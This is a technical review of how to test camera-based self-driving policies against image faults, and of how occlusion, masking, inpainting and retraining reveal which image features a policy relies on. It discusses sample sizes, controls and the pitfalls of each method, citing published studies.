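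The group also compared the five worst conditions by mean squared error with the five worst by failure rate and found no overlap. This is weaker evidence than the individual mismatches and the moderate correlation. The group appears to have done only one run per tested level, so each level's failure rate is either 0% or 100%. About half of the roughly 70 camera runs failed, so all of those conditions tie for worst and the choice of five among them is largely arbitrary.

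The route explains part of the mismatch. Failures clustered at the start, at the turns in the middle and at a spot near the end. In one cluster, the car took a turn slightly too wide, began to recover and then drifted into the parked cars behind the bend. If such a bend lasts 5 seconds in a 128-second recording, it supplies only about 4% of the frames. An error there barely affects the average, while a harmless wobble on a straight section may dominate it.

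An earlier experiment found even less agreement. Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*, tested a 1:10 scale robot car that steered between two lines in a laboratory using one colour camera. They applied five faults at three levels, first to recorded images and then while the robot drove. On a scale where the worst condition in each test scores 1, slight chromatic aberration, which shifts the colour channels against each other, scored 0.99 on recorded images but 0.17 in driving, the lowest of the 15 conditions. The worst condition in driving was medium speckle noise, which had scored 0.78 on recorded images. Across all 15 conditions, the rank correlation (ρ) between the two sets of scores is only 0.25.

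Some of that disagreement is probably measurement error. Each driving score comes from a single run of about six seconds. The robot had no positioning system, so Khound's group calculated its path by integrating accelerometer readings twice. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² would produce a position error of 0.9 metres after six seconds, which is large for a car less than half a metre long. The group presents the figures as an illustration of the method and warns that the results are hard to repeat.

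Planners show a similar mismatch even without a camera fault. *Bridging Past and Future* reports Bench2Drive results in which its own planner has an average L2 error of 0.71 metres on recorded images and a driving score of 50.06. One version of another planner, TCP, has a larger error of 1.70 metres but a higher driving score of 59.90. If L2 error cannot rank planners by how well they drive without a fault, a small rise in L2 error under a camera fault is weak evidence that driving would remain safe.

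### Faults that come and go

Most closed-loop tests leave the fault in place for the whole run. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) does so on CARLA routes, replaying each route with a damaged camera, with a damaged laser scanner, and with both damaged. A constant fault is a suitable way to represent dirt or a crack, but a loose cable or electrical interference may affect only some frames.

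Sahu's group tested this by altering every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame at 20 frames per second. The table gives the driving scores of Transfuser and Interfuser when the frames were altered with coloured stripes. Interfuser has an additional safety controller.

| Agent and severity | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 |
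| Transfuser, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Transfuser, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, low | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Interfuser, medium | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, high | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

On clean images, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. Transfuser's score did not drop with severe stripes in every fourth frame, but it fell by almost 80 points with stripes in every eleventh frame. Interfuser scored higher with some faults than without any. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the stripes happen to cover something important at a critical moment. That is plausible, but each cell describes a single route, and one extra collision with a vehicle is enough to reduce a score from 100 to 60. The table is better evidence of how much single runs vary than of how interval or severity affects driving.

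The pattern was more regular with strong blur, where scores rose as blurred frames became less frequent. With blur on every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame, Transfuser scored 0.1, 18 and 36, and Interfuser scored 1.5, 26.1 and 70. Even at the longest interval, with fewer than two blurred frames per second, both agents scored lower than in their clean runs.

A description of an intermittent fault should include both the number of damaged frames and how they are spread over time. Twenty damaged frames in a row last one second at this frame rate, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres without a good image. If the same twenty frames are spread evenly over eleven seconds, the car never travels more than 0.7 metres between a damaged frame and the next good one. A tester can separate the two effects by keeping the number of damaged frames constant and varying the length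 of each burst. Triggering the burst at a set place on the route, such as the entrance to a bend, ensures that the fault occurs in the same situation in every run.

### Losing one camera of several

*Bridging Past and Future* tested a six-camera planner with only its front camera, and the collision rate rose. The test used recorded nuScenes images, so these collisions were in planned paths, not actual driving. The planner also drove in CARLA, but only with all its cameras intact, and it completed just 22.73% of its routes. Losing a camera could therefore reduce success by at most 23 percentage points, and many failures would have nothing to do with the camera. A lost-view test needs routes that the planner normally completes.

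The routes also have to include situations where the missing camera matters. Losing the left camera may change nothing on an empty straight road but could cause a collision at a junction with traffic from the left. A useful test therefore blanks one camera at a time and includes at least one situation that depends on each camera, such as crossing traffic for the side cameras and a lane change with a faster car behind for the rear camera.

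The views of neighbouring cameras often overlap, so the tester should record whether the important road user was still visible in another image. If the camera fails just after a cyclist has appeared, a planner with a memory may still have a record of the cyclist from earlier frames. A fault that starts after the cyclist comes into view therefore tests the planner's memory, so the tester should start it earlier to test the loss of the camera.

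### How many runs are enough

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of clean runs and 85% of runs with a fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each condition. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.85, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 137

or roughly 140. Ceccarelli and Secci's 150 runs per fault just meet this standard, but the 50 runs for each type of route do not. Their 4 collisions on clean images and 6 with banding correspond to rates of 2.7% and 4%. Confirming a difference that small would take about 2,800 runs per condition.

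A single run establishes very little. If all n runs of a test succeed, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 95% after one success, 26% after ten and 2% after 140. The Passat's one successful run with greyscale at level 5 is therefore encouraging but far from proof that the network drives safely without colour.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs. In a paired analysis, such as McNemar's test, only pairs with different outcomes count as evidence. If the fault has no effect, routes that succeed only on clean images should be as common as routes that succeed only with the fault. If six pairs differ and the policy fails with the fault in all six, the two-sided p-value is about 0.03. In the 95% and 85% example, about 76 pairs are enough if every route that fails on clean images also fails with the fault. If the two outcomes in a pair are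 unrelated, the number of pairs needed returns to about 140.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. Repeating one route with one seed in a deterministic simulator adds no information, and varying only the seed still tests the same bends. The runs should therefore cover many routes and traffic patterns, each driven once with clean images and once with altered ones.

On a real road, so many runs quickly become impractical. Driving 450 metres at 20 km/h takes 81 seconds, so 140 runs take over three hours, without the return trips. Repeating them for five levels of each of the 37 camera effects that were fast enough for the Passat would take nearly 600 hours. It is faster to start at the most severe level and work down until a run succeeds, as Lambertenghi's group did, and then repeat the runs around the level where failures begin.

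A simulator makes the repetitions practical, but its images and physics are only approximations. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark that pairs familiar driving situations with changed ones, describes robustness in the simulator as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. "Not sufficient" is hard to dispute, but "necessary" is less certain, because a policy might fail on a simulator's artificial textures and still cope with a real street. The large differences between Udacity and Donkey Car are a reason to repeat important results in a second simulator before testing them on a real car.

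## Finding which parts of the image a policy uses

When a car swerves because mud hides part of its camera image, the driving test does not show which of the hidden objects the policy needed. To find out, a tester can change one part of a recorded image at a time.

The tester can slide a block across the image, cover a whole region, mask particular objects, or move, add or remove things in the scene. The more specific the change, the more the tester has to know about the scene beforehand.

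### Sliding a block across the image

This procedure needs no knowledge of what the image contains:

1. Run the policy on the clean image and save its output y.
2. Cover a small square in the top left corner with a neutral fill value, run the policy again and save the new output y′.
3. Record the change y′ − y at the centre of the square.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.
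5. Draw the recorded changes as a heat map.

For a steering network, it helps to keep the sign of the change in steering. Covering the left lane line may turn the wheel one way and covering the right line the other, and a map of absolute changes would hide that difference.

Drews, Goldfain and colleagues (2017), in *Aggressive Deep Driving*, applied the method to a 1:5 scale car that raced around an oval dirt track. They filled the block with the dataset's average pixel value, which becomes zero after normalisation. Their network turned each camera image into a cost map, a bird's-eye grid with low values in the middle of the track and higher values towards the edges, and a separate controller chose a path through the grid.

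Covering the inside of the next corner had the most effect, covering the top of a building had some, and covering the sky had little. A building is a useful landmark only on its own track, so its effect hints that the network had partly memorised the place. These findings are historical and concern the cost map rather than the steering, but the algorithm is still useful.

Drews and colleagues scaled each heat map so that zero error was black and its largest error was white. Every map therefore has a white spot, even if its largest error is trivial, and readers cannot compare brightness between images. A published map needs a scale in degrees or metres.

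**Block size.** The group tried blocks 6, 10 and 20 pixels wide. On their 640 × 512 images, the largest covers only 0.12% of the picture. A small block gives a precise location but may hide too little, because a network can easily fill in a six-pixel gap in a long track edge. A larger block may cover the kerb along with the lane line. Because of perspective, a block that hides a distant car completely may hide only one wheel of a near one. Running several sizes is therefore safer than choosing one.

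**Stride.** For an image W pixels wide and H high, a block of width b and a stride s require

n = (⌊(W − b)/s⌋ + 1) × (⌊(H − b)/s⌋ + 1)

runs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20-pixel blocks on a 640 × 512 image, a stride of 20 needs 800 runs, a stride of 10 needs 3,150, and a stride of 1 needs 306,153. The network on the race car processed about 40 images per second, so these would take 20 seconds, 79 seconds and just over two hours for a single image.

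A stride larger than the block leaves gaps. Half the block width is a sensible compromise, because nearly every point then falls inside four different blocks. Much smaller strides smooth the map but add little detail, since neighbouring blocks share almost all their pixels. Because of the rounding in the formula, a stride of 20 leaves the bottom 12 rows of the image uncovered, and these rows show the road closest to the car. An extra row of blocks along the bottom edge covers them.

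### Searching six cameras at once

Planners with six cameras make the search far more expensive. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, replace the square block with superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The borders of such patches tend to follow the outlines of objects. The method scores a set of patches S by removing it and also by keeping it while removing everything else:

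F(S) = λ₁ · ‖ŷ(without S) − ŷ‖ − λ₂ · ‖ŷ(only S) − ŷ‖

Here ŷ is the path planned from the complete images, and the two λ values are weights. The score is high if removing S changes the path a lot and keeping only S hardly changes it. To save time, the search first ranks groups of adjacent patches, then the patches inside each group.

Even so, one sample took between 174 and 1,270 seconds, depending on the planner. A search without the grouping took up to 6,361 seconds. At 1,270 seconds each, a thousand samples would take one machine about 15 days. RISE, an older method that averages the effects of many random masks, was slightly slower than the grouped search and ranked the patches less accurately.

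Statistics of how concentrated a map is also predicted whether the planned path would hit something, with an AUROC of about 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the number and layout of objects in the scene scored only 0.55 to 0.64. This suggests that the maps capture something real about the planner, but not that concentrated reliance causes the collisions.

### Covering the sky, the roadside or the road

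To test whether a policy needs a whole region, such as the sky, the tester outlines the region, covers it and runs the policy once more for each region and image. A heat map made by covering small blocks cannot show this, because most of the sky always stays visible.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller*, tested which parts of the image a steering network used in TORCS, a racing simulator. A person drove 13 tracks without traffic at 60 km/h, and a small network learned to steer from 33,700 images from those drives. The researchers then covered one region of the image at a time with a white polygon. The network's steering stayed close to the human's when the sky was covered, but it was slightly off when the roadside was covered and completely wrong when the road was covered.

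They also trained three new controllers, each on images with one region always white, and tested them on five new tracks with nothing covered. The table shows how many seconds each controller stayed in its lane.

| Track | Trained on full images | Trained without sky | Trained without roadside | Trained without road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-track1 | 65 | 62 | 62 | 10 |
| E-track4 | Finished | 331 | 128 | 13 |
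| Motorway | Finished | Finished | Finished | 14 |
| Spring | 444 | 447 | 445 | 13 |
| Torovo | 97 | 96 | 97 | 12 |

E-track4 has no sharp turns, but its roadside is a mixture of grass and sand. At 60 km/h on this track, the controller trained without sky covered about 5.5 kilometres, the one trained without roadside about 2.1 kilometres, and the one trained without road about 210 metres. On the other four tracks, the controllers trained without sky and without roadside did about as well as the one trained on full images. The driving test therefore ranks roadside above sky because of the results on E-track4 alone.

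Retraining also measures what a new controller can learn from the rest of the picture, whereas covering a region tests what the original controller used. In these drives, the missing region was visible again, although the retrained controller had never seen it in training. For the controller trained without sky, mean steering error rose from 0.00018 with the sky covered to 0.00061 with it visible, so the unfamiliar sky may partly explain why it left E-track4 after 331 seconds.

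The result for the road is better supported. Even on images that matched its training, the controller trained without the road had an error about 30 times that of the one trained without sky. These are historical results from a small network on empty tracks. They also do not show which part of the road matters, because the polygon hid asphalt, markings and road edges together.

### Removing one semantic label

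In *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, Khan, Schön and Wenzel (2019) gave their steering network in CARLA 13 semantic label channels instead of colours. Each channel maps where one label, such as road, road line, sidewalk, fence or vehicle, appears in the image. To separate the labels' effects on steering, they set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much the steering error grew.

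Removing sidewalks and road lines increased the error most, followed by roads and fences. Road lines occupy far fewer pixels than the road surface, so the size of the removed area cannot explain this order.

Label channels differ greatly from colour channels. Blanking red changes almost every pixel, but cars, kerbs and lines usually remain visible in green and blue. Zeroing the road-line channel removes every line and nothing else, so it resembles a very precise partial occlusion. The simulator supplied the labels, but a real car would have to calculate them from the camera's colour image, so a single colour fault could corrupt all 13 label channels.

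Zeroing a channel produces unusual input, because pixels that normally have one label now have none. Khan and colleagues suggest relabelling the lane lines as road instead, which is like painting over them to match the asphalt.

They also merged the 13 labels into seven, putting pedestrians, vegetation, walls and buildings into the class "other". The steering error on test images hardly changed, from 0.00915 to 0.00911. However, a masking test can detect reliance on part of an image only in the outputs it measures. This network controlled only the steering, with a fixed throttle, and the usual response to a pedestrian is to brake, so the result doesn't show that a driving policy can treat pedestrians and vegetation alike.

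### Masking road users and an equal area elsewhere

As with the lane line and the bare asphalt beside it, an object mask needs a control mask of the same size. For a whole dataset, the tester can place the control at random:

1. Locate every visible road user in each frame the policy receives, using labels or an object detector.
2. Cover them in all frames and record the change in output.
3. Return to the clean frames, cover an equal area at random and record that change.
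4. Compare the two changes scene by scene.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-JEPA*, ran this test on a planner that takes four frames from a front camera, the car's recent positions and a route command. From these it predicts an "intent", a list of 8,192 numbers that describes the coming path, and uses it to look up similar paths in a library of recorded drives. The group measured the change in intent as

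Δ = 1 − cos(Z, Z′)

where Z is the intent from the clean frames and Z′ the intent from the masked ones. The value is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Over 15,364 scenes, masking all road users gave a mean change of 0.080, compared with 0.027 for the random mask. The road-user mask had the larger effect in 71.1% of scenes. We would expect around 50% if road users mattered no more than anything else, so this is good evidence that the planner is more sensitive to the areas covered by the road-user mask than to an average part of the image.

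In the remaining 28.9%, or about 4,400 scenes, the random mask had at least as much effect as the road-user mask. The cars in those scenes may have been irrelevant, or the random mask may have landed on the road ahead. One random mask per scene is not enough to tell which. A tester could draw 19 random masks for each scene and check whether the road-user mask has the largest effect of the 20. For an unimportant object, that would happen by chance in about 5% of scenes. This takes 21 runs per scene instead of three.

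The two masks also differ in position and shape. Vehicles are usually on the road and near the horizon, while a random mask often falls on sky or buildings. The planner's training also included images with randomly erased patches, which may have made it more tolerant of random masks than of car-shaped ones. A fairer control would move the same car's outline sideways to a spot without road users.

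The change in intent is also hard to interpret because it has no unit. For a few scenes, *Auto-JEPA* also reports the effect on the planned path. In one of them, hiding the vehicle directly ahead changed the path substantially, while hiding a vehicle in the next lane left it almost unchanged. These examples fit the group's claim that the planner responds mainly to vehicles that affect its driving, but a handful of chosen scenes cannot establish it. A proper test would require masking vehicles one at a time across the whole dataset.

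### Moving what the policy steers by

Masking an object can show that a policy's output depends on it, but not whether the output responds to it sensibly. Moving the object can test this. If a lane line moves to the right, a policy that follows the line should steer right too, and further right for a larger shift.

The PilotNet team tested this in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. They first made a heat map from the network's own activity. Starting at the deepest convolutional layer, they averaged the activity, enlarged the result to the size of the layer below and multiplied the two maps, and continued in this way down to the image. This is very fast because it needs only one run of the network. They then used shifts to check whether the highlighted areas really controlled the steering:

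1. Select all pixels above a threshold in the heat map and add a margin of 30 pixels around them.
2. Shift the selected pixels sideways and leave the background in place.
3. Shift the background and leave the selected pixels in place.
4. Shift the whole image.
5. Compare the steering changes at each distance.

Across 200 images, shifting the selected pixels changed the median steering output linearly with the shift distance, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. A visual artefact at the edge of the shifted area might well disturb the steering, but would be unlikely to do so in proportion to the shift distance and in the right direction.

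The test's weak point is its 30-pixel margin, which would take in much of the road around each highlighted line in DAVE-2's 66-pixel-high images. A larger selected area makes the test easier to pass, so a useful control would be to shift a randomly chosen area of the same size. The 2017 network is now of historical interest, but a proportional response is still one of the most convincing signs that a policy uses a feature.

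### Deleting road users in a simulator

A simulator can delete an object and draw whatever was behind it, so the tester needs no fill value. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study Alberti, a policy that learned to drive from simple computer-drawn images. The researchers deleted one nearby road user at a time, about 88,000 in all, and recorded the changes in the probability of braking and in "value", the policy's estimate of how well the drive will go. For comparison, they ran the same test on a policy that reads the exact positions of all nearby road users, including hidden ones.

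Alberti's response shrank as more of the road user was hidden and reached zero when it was fully hidden. The zero is expected, because deleting something invisible leaves the image unchanged, but it is a useful check that the procedure adds no noise. The other policy still responded to hidden road users. In another test, the group moved a pedestrian along a path behind a parked vehicle, and Alberti's braking response peaked where the pedestrian was in full view. The 88,000 deletions come from only 16 scenes, which limits the breadth of the evidence.

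The same study includes an example of what deletion can miss. Alberti slowed down as it approached a blind corner whether or not a car was hidden behind it, so it was evidently responding to the visible corner. Deleting road users one by one would never reveal this, because the tester would have to remove the building at the corner.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) applies deletion to a CARLA planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. It uses the resulting change in driving to evaluate methods that rely on attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that researchers often treat as measures of importance.

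### Editing real camera images

When an object is removed from a real image, an image model has to generate the background behind it, which is called inpainting. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a planner's written reasoning identifies as important. It measures the resulting change in the planned path relative to the change caused by blanking the cameras, which makes planners with different sensitivity to images easier to compare. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes each detected object in turn and prefers inpainting to black or blurred fills because the edited image stays closer to the training data.

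In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a pedestrian from each of several hundred real frames and tested six published driving policies. They checked the edits with an independent detector, which found the pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. They also inpainted patches of empty road, which changed the policies' plans by only 5% to 17% as much as removing the pedestrian did, so inpainting itself explains little of the effect.

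But the effect was small. Giving the image a dark, blue, night-like look moved every policy's plan further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path. With the pedestrian visible, the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). One policy, SimLingo, moved its plan towards the pedestrian more often than away. It was trained in a simulator, so real images were unlike those it had trained on.

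A changed plan is therefore not necessarily safer, and reports should give the direction of the change as well as its size. The recorded car was often standing still, so the group also gave the policies artificial speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. These speeds may not have fitted the images, which makes the 1.9% less certain.

Editors can also add things. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, automated the process for a planner with a single front camera:

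1. An object detector lists what is in the image.
2. A vision-language model proposes at most one edit that suits the scene, such as a pedestrian where there is a crossing.
3. The software checks the proposal against a fixed list of permitted edits.
4. An image model carries out the edit.
5. The planner runs on both images with the same route command and motion history.

The editing produced 615 images from 1,000 scenes. Of these, 193 had a green light changed to red, 145 had a pedestrian added, 95 had a red light changed to green, and 46 had a stop sign added. In one example, changing the light to red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path.

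One edit put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted several parked cars, so any of these could have caused a change in the path. Another put a pedestrian on a pavement well away from the car's path, where the right response is to do nothing. Testers therefore need to check each edit for unwanted changes and for relevance to driving.

Gagvani and colleagues also analysed the planner's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates this activity into a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They combined 9,000 images with three route commands and two motion histories. About 33% of the variation in the features involved the image, alone or in combination with the other inputs. The remaining 67% came from the command and the motion history. An image edit may therefore have little effect because the other inputs dominate. However,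 the split depends on the chosen contrasts, and the differences between left and right or stopped and moving are large.

They then artificially increased one feature at a time to see whether the planner braked. Across the stop-inducing edits, the braking effect had the same sign as the feature's response to the edit in 61% of cases, and the correlation was only 0.17. This is weak evidence that these features connect a red light or a pedestrian to the brakes.

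### Choosing between the procedures

| Procedure | Extra runs per image | Can locate | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding block | Hundreds or thousands | Unexpected cues, such as a building beside the track | Features much larger than the block |
| Named region | One per region | A broad area that the policy needs | The object within that area |
| Object mask with random control | Two or more | Objects that matter more than average image content | Anything without a label, such as a shadow |
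| Moving, adding or removing | One per edit, plus making and checking the image | Whether the output changes in the right direction | Features that nobody thought to edit |

A coarse block scan is a good first test of an unfamiliar policy because it can reveal cues that nobody thought to list. Suppose a scan of 30 images shows a strong effect along a guard rail. The tester can then mask the rail in 300 other images, using 19 masks of the same shape elsewhere as controls. If masking the rail has a clearly larger effect than the controls, the tester can shift the rail by six different distances to see whether the steering follows it.

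At 800 blocks per image, the scan takes about 32,000 runs. A small steering network that processes 40 images per second would finish in 13 minutes, while a large planner that needs a second per run would take almost nine hours.

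## When a change in driving shows reliance on a feature

Suppose a tester covers the left lane marking in a recorded image and the policy steers 2° further to the right. It is tempting to conclude that the policy relies on the marking, but that conclusion needs three premises:

1. The mask removes the marking and nothing else.
2. The fill value adds no signal of its own.
3. No other input carries the same information.

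If all three are true, the size of the change measures how much the policy relies on the marking in that scene. A mask that hides too much, or a fill that disturbs the policy, usually makes reliance look greater than it is. If another input can replace the marking, reliance looks smaller than it is.

### What else the mask removes

A mask wide enough to hide a painted line in every frame usually covers some asphalt too, and perhaps the foot of the kerb. A mask that is too tight leaves traces, such as the shadow of an erased parked van, and the policy may still respond to them. Widening the mask in steps, say by 2, 5 and 10 pixels, helps the tester find both problems. If the steering changes sharply at the step where the mask reaches the kerb, the kerb is probably responsible.

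Preprocessing can also spread the effect of a mask across the whole image. Suppose the software subtracts each image's mean brightness instead of a fixed constant. A black patch over a tenth of an image with a mean of 120 lowers the mean to about 108, so every uncovered pixel reaches the policy about 12 levels brighter than it would without the patch. The mask therefore changes how the road appears to the policy as well as hiding the line.

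It is especially hard to isolate one feature by removing a colour channel. Setting blue to zero makes white paint look yellow, turns a blue sign almost black and tints the asphalt. If the policy then drives differently, "the policy relies on blue" could mean that it responded to any of these changes.

### How a fill becomes a signal

Training adjusts a network's weights using only the images in its training set. If none of them contained a black square, the network still produces a steering command for an image with one, but training has not prepared it to steer sensibly in that case. The steering may change because of the square itself, regardless of what it covers.

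*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in image classifiers and called it missingness bias. The researchers blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in 10,000 photographs and recorded how ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified them. When half of each image was black, the network assigned many of the images to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, so almost any part of a picture would have seemed important.

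In a steering network, the same bias might pull the steering to one side or return it to straight ahead. Jain's group did not test driving policies, so the size of the effect in them is uncertain.

They also tested LIME, which repeatedly covers image regions with a fill colour and scores each region by its influence on the model's answer. They ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-scoring regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed little more than randomly selected ones would.

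A tester can check whether the fill colour affects a driving policy's heat map by making one map with grey blocks and another with brown ones, then counting how many of the 20 most influential blocks appear in both. With 800 blocks, two random selections of 20 would share 0.5 blocks on average. If the maps share 15, the fill colour matters little, although the policy could still be reacting to the blocks' edges in both maps.

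A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, which lets a tester hide a region without filling it. Each patch becomes a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and the tester can drop the tokens of the hidden region. In Jain's experiments, a small transformer usually gave the same answer even with large parts of the image missing. This method could suit planners that use a transformer to process images, but it does not work for a convolutional network such as DAVE-2. It also doesn't help with channel faults, because each token combines the red, green and blue of its patch.

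Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that the bias is often superficial. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores z:

z′ = Wz + b

The correction uses a matrix W and a vector b, chosen so that the corrected output on a masked image matches the network's output on the clean one. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the bias and was often competitive with retraining. A separate correction is recommended for each fraction of the input removed.

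For a policy with a single steering output, W and b would each be one number. If random masks pull the steering 3° to the right in every frame, b can cancel the pull. The tester should fit the correction on randomly placed masks, because a correction fitted on masks over the lane line would cancel the change that the test should measure.

### Removing a feature and retraining

A network can also learn to classify images that contain the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. ResNet-50 networks trained on clean images classified 76.68% of the clean test images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. Networks trained on the altered images classified 63.53% of the altered test images correctly. Training with the fill therefore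 recovered about 63 points of the 76-point drop, so missing information explains at most about 13 points.

However, retraining creates a different network, as Hooker's group acknowledge. If the new network succeeds, the remaining pixels contain enough information for the task, but the original network may still have depended on the removed pixels.

Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference with artificial data. Each example had 16 numbers, all containing a shared disturbance η, and four of them also contained a signal z about a tenth as strong. When they removed the 12 numbers without the signal first, the original model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models did not. They treat the original model's decline as misleading because the removed numbers held no information about the answer.

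Another interpretation is that the original model did rely on the signal-free numbers. Suppose one number is z/10 + η, where z is the signal and η is a disturbance, and another is just η. Subtracting the second from the first leaves z/10, so the second number is useful even though it contains no signal. If a tester replaces it with its average, zero, the disturbance swamps the signal. Hooker's group used a least-squares model, which would use the signal-free numbers in this way. The retrained models could cancel the disturbance using the four numbers that remained. A steering network might similarly use the sky to adjust for the brightness of the day, and retraining without sky would not reveal this reliance.

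Failure after retraining is more informative. If new policies cannot learn to steer without a feature and the original steers well, the original must be using that feature. The 2017 racing-simulator experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to this case. When they covered the road in every training image, the training error quickly levelled off at about 0.02. On test images with the same region covered as in training, the error was 0.0056 for the controller trained without the road and 0.0019 for the one trained without the roadside. Both controllers had trained with the white fill, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment used only one small network, and a better one might have learned more from the roadside.

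**The outline of the mask.** Retraining can also give the network an unintended clue, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found. Suppose half of the images show left bends and half show right bends, and a black mask follows the lane line in each. The mask hides the line but has the same curve, so a retrained policy can learn to steer by the mask. Rong's group describe the problem with the equation

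I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where C is the correct answer (here left or right), M the mask and x′ the masked image. The left side is the information, in bits, that the masked image gives about the answer. On the right are the information in the visible pixels, the information in the mask's outline, and a term that cancels the outline's contribution if the fill conceals it.

If the visible pixels contain no information about the bend's direction, the first term is 0 bits. The outline contains 1 bit because it distinguishes two equally likely directions. Black fill leaves the outline visible, so the last term is 0 bits and the masked image contains 1 bit about the direction. If the fill matches the asphalt so well that the mask is undetectable, the last term is 1 bit and the total is 0 bits.

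Rong's group therefore estimate the missing pixels from their neighbours, add noise and skip the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) still trains on altered images but places the masks without regard to the image's content or label, so their outlines give no clue to either. A mask that has to follow a lane line depends on the image's content, so its fill has to blend in with the surrounding pixels.

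The arrangement of the missing pixels still matters after a network is retrained on masked images. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, retrained networks on bird photographs with half of each image missing. The networks scored 71.0% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle.

Hooker's group designed their procedure to compare heat maps. It rates a map higher if covering the pixels the map ranks as most important causes a larger drop in accuracy. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its rating in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. They attribute this to blurred maps producing larger, more connected masks. A driving test that compares a solid mask over a car with a control mask of scattered pixels has the same bias.

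### Two lane lines that can replace each other

On an empty road, either lane line may be enough to show where the lane goes. Suppose a policy's steering command ranges from −1 to 1, and hiding either line alone changes it by 0.01, while hiding both changes it by 0.40. A tester who hid only one line at a time would wrongly conclude that the policy hardly uses lane lines.

If the two effects added up, hiding both lines would change the steering by 0.02. The actual change is 0.40, and the other 0.38 appears only when both lines are hidden. A common way to divide the total is the Shapley value, which averages each line's effect over both orders of removal. Hiding the left line changes the steering by 0.01 if it is hidden first and by 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39 if it is hidden second. Its share is therefore 0.20, which is 20 times the effect of hiding it alone.

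Hiding both lines also needs a control, with two masks of the same shape on bare asphalt. If the control masks change the steering by 0.35, most of the 0.40 change from hiding the lines is probably a reaction to having two masks in the image.

The effects of hiding two features can cancel out. On a straight road, a policy that keeps to the middle of the lane might steer 0.20 to the left when one lane line is hidden and 0.20 to the right when the other is hidden. Hiding both might then leave its steering unchanged, even though it uses both lines. Testing each mask alone as well as in pairs, and recording the direction of each change, reveals the cancellation.

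A set of n features has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to hide, or 15 for four features and 1,023 for ten. Testing ten features singly and in pairs takes only 55 masks. This finds pairs of features that can replace each other, but misses groups of three, such as two lane lines and a kerb.

### What a planner can do with blank cameras

A planner's average error can be low even without images. A blind planner that always expects the car to continue straight ahead at its current speed, here 10 metres per second, has zero error on a straight road driven at constant speed. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the car departs from the predicted line by roughly s²/(2R), where s is the distance driven and R the radius. That is 0.5 metres after one second, 2 metres after two and 4.5 metres after three, an average of 2.3 metres.

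If three quarters of the recording is straight driving and the rest is such bends, the overall error is only 0.58 metres. The six-camera planner in *Bridging Past and Future* had almost the same error, 0.59 metres, with all its cameras working. The roads here are invented, but the calculation shows why a low average error is poor evidence that a planner uses its cameras.

To test whether a driving policy relies on its camera images, the tester blanks every camera and leaves the speed and route command as recorded. If the path hardly changes, the images made little difference in those scenes. A large change is harder to interpret, because it may come from missing information or from a reaction to the unfamiliar blank images.

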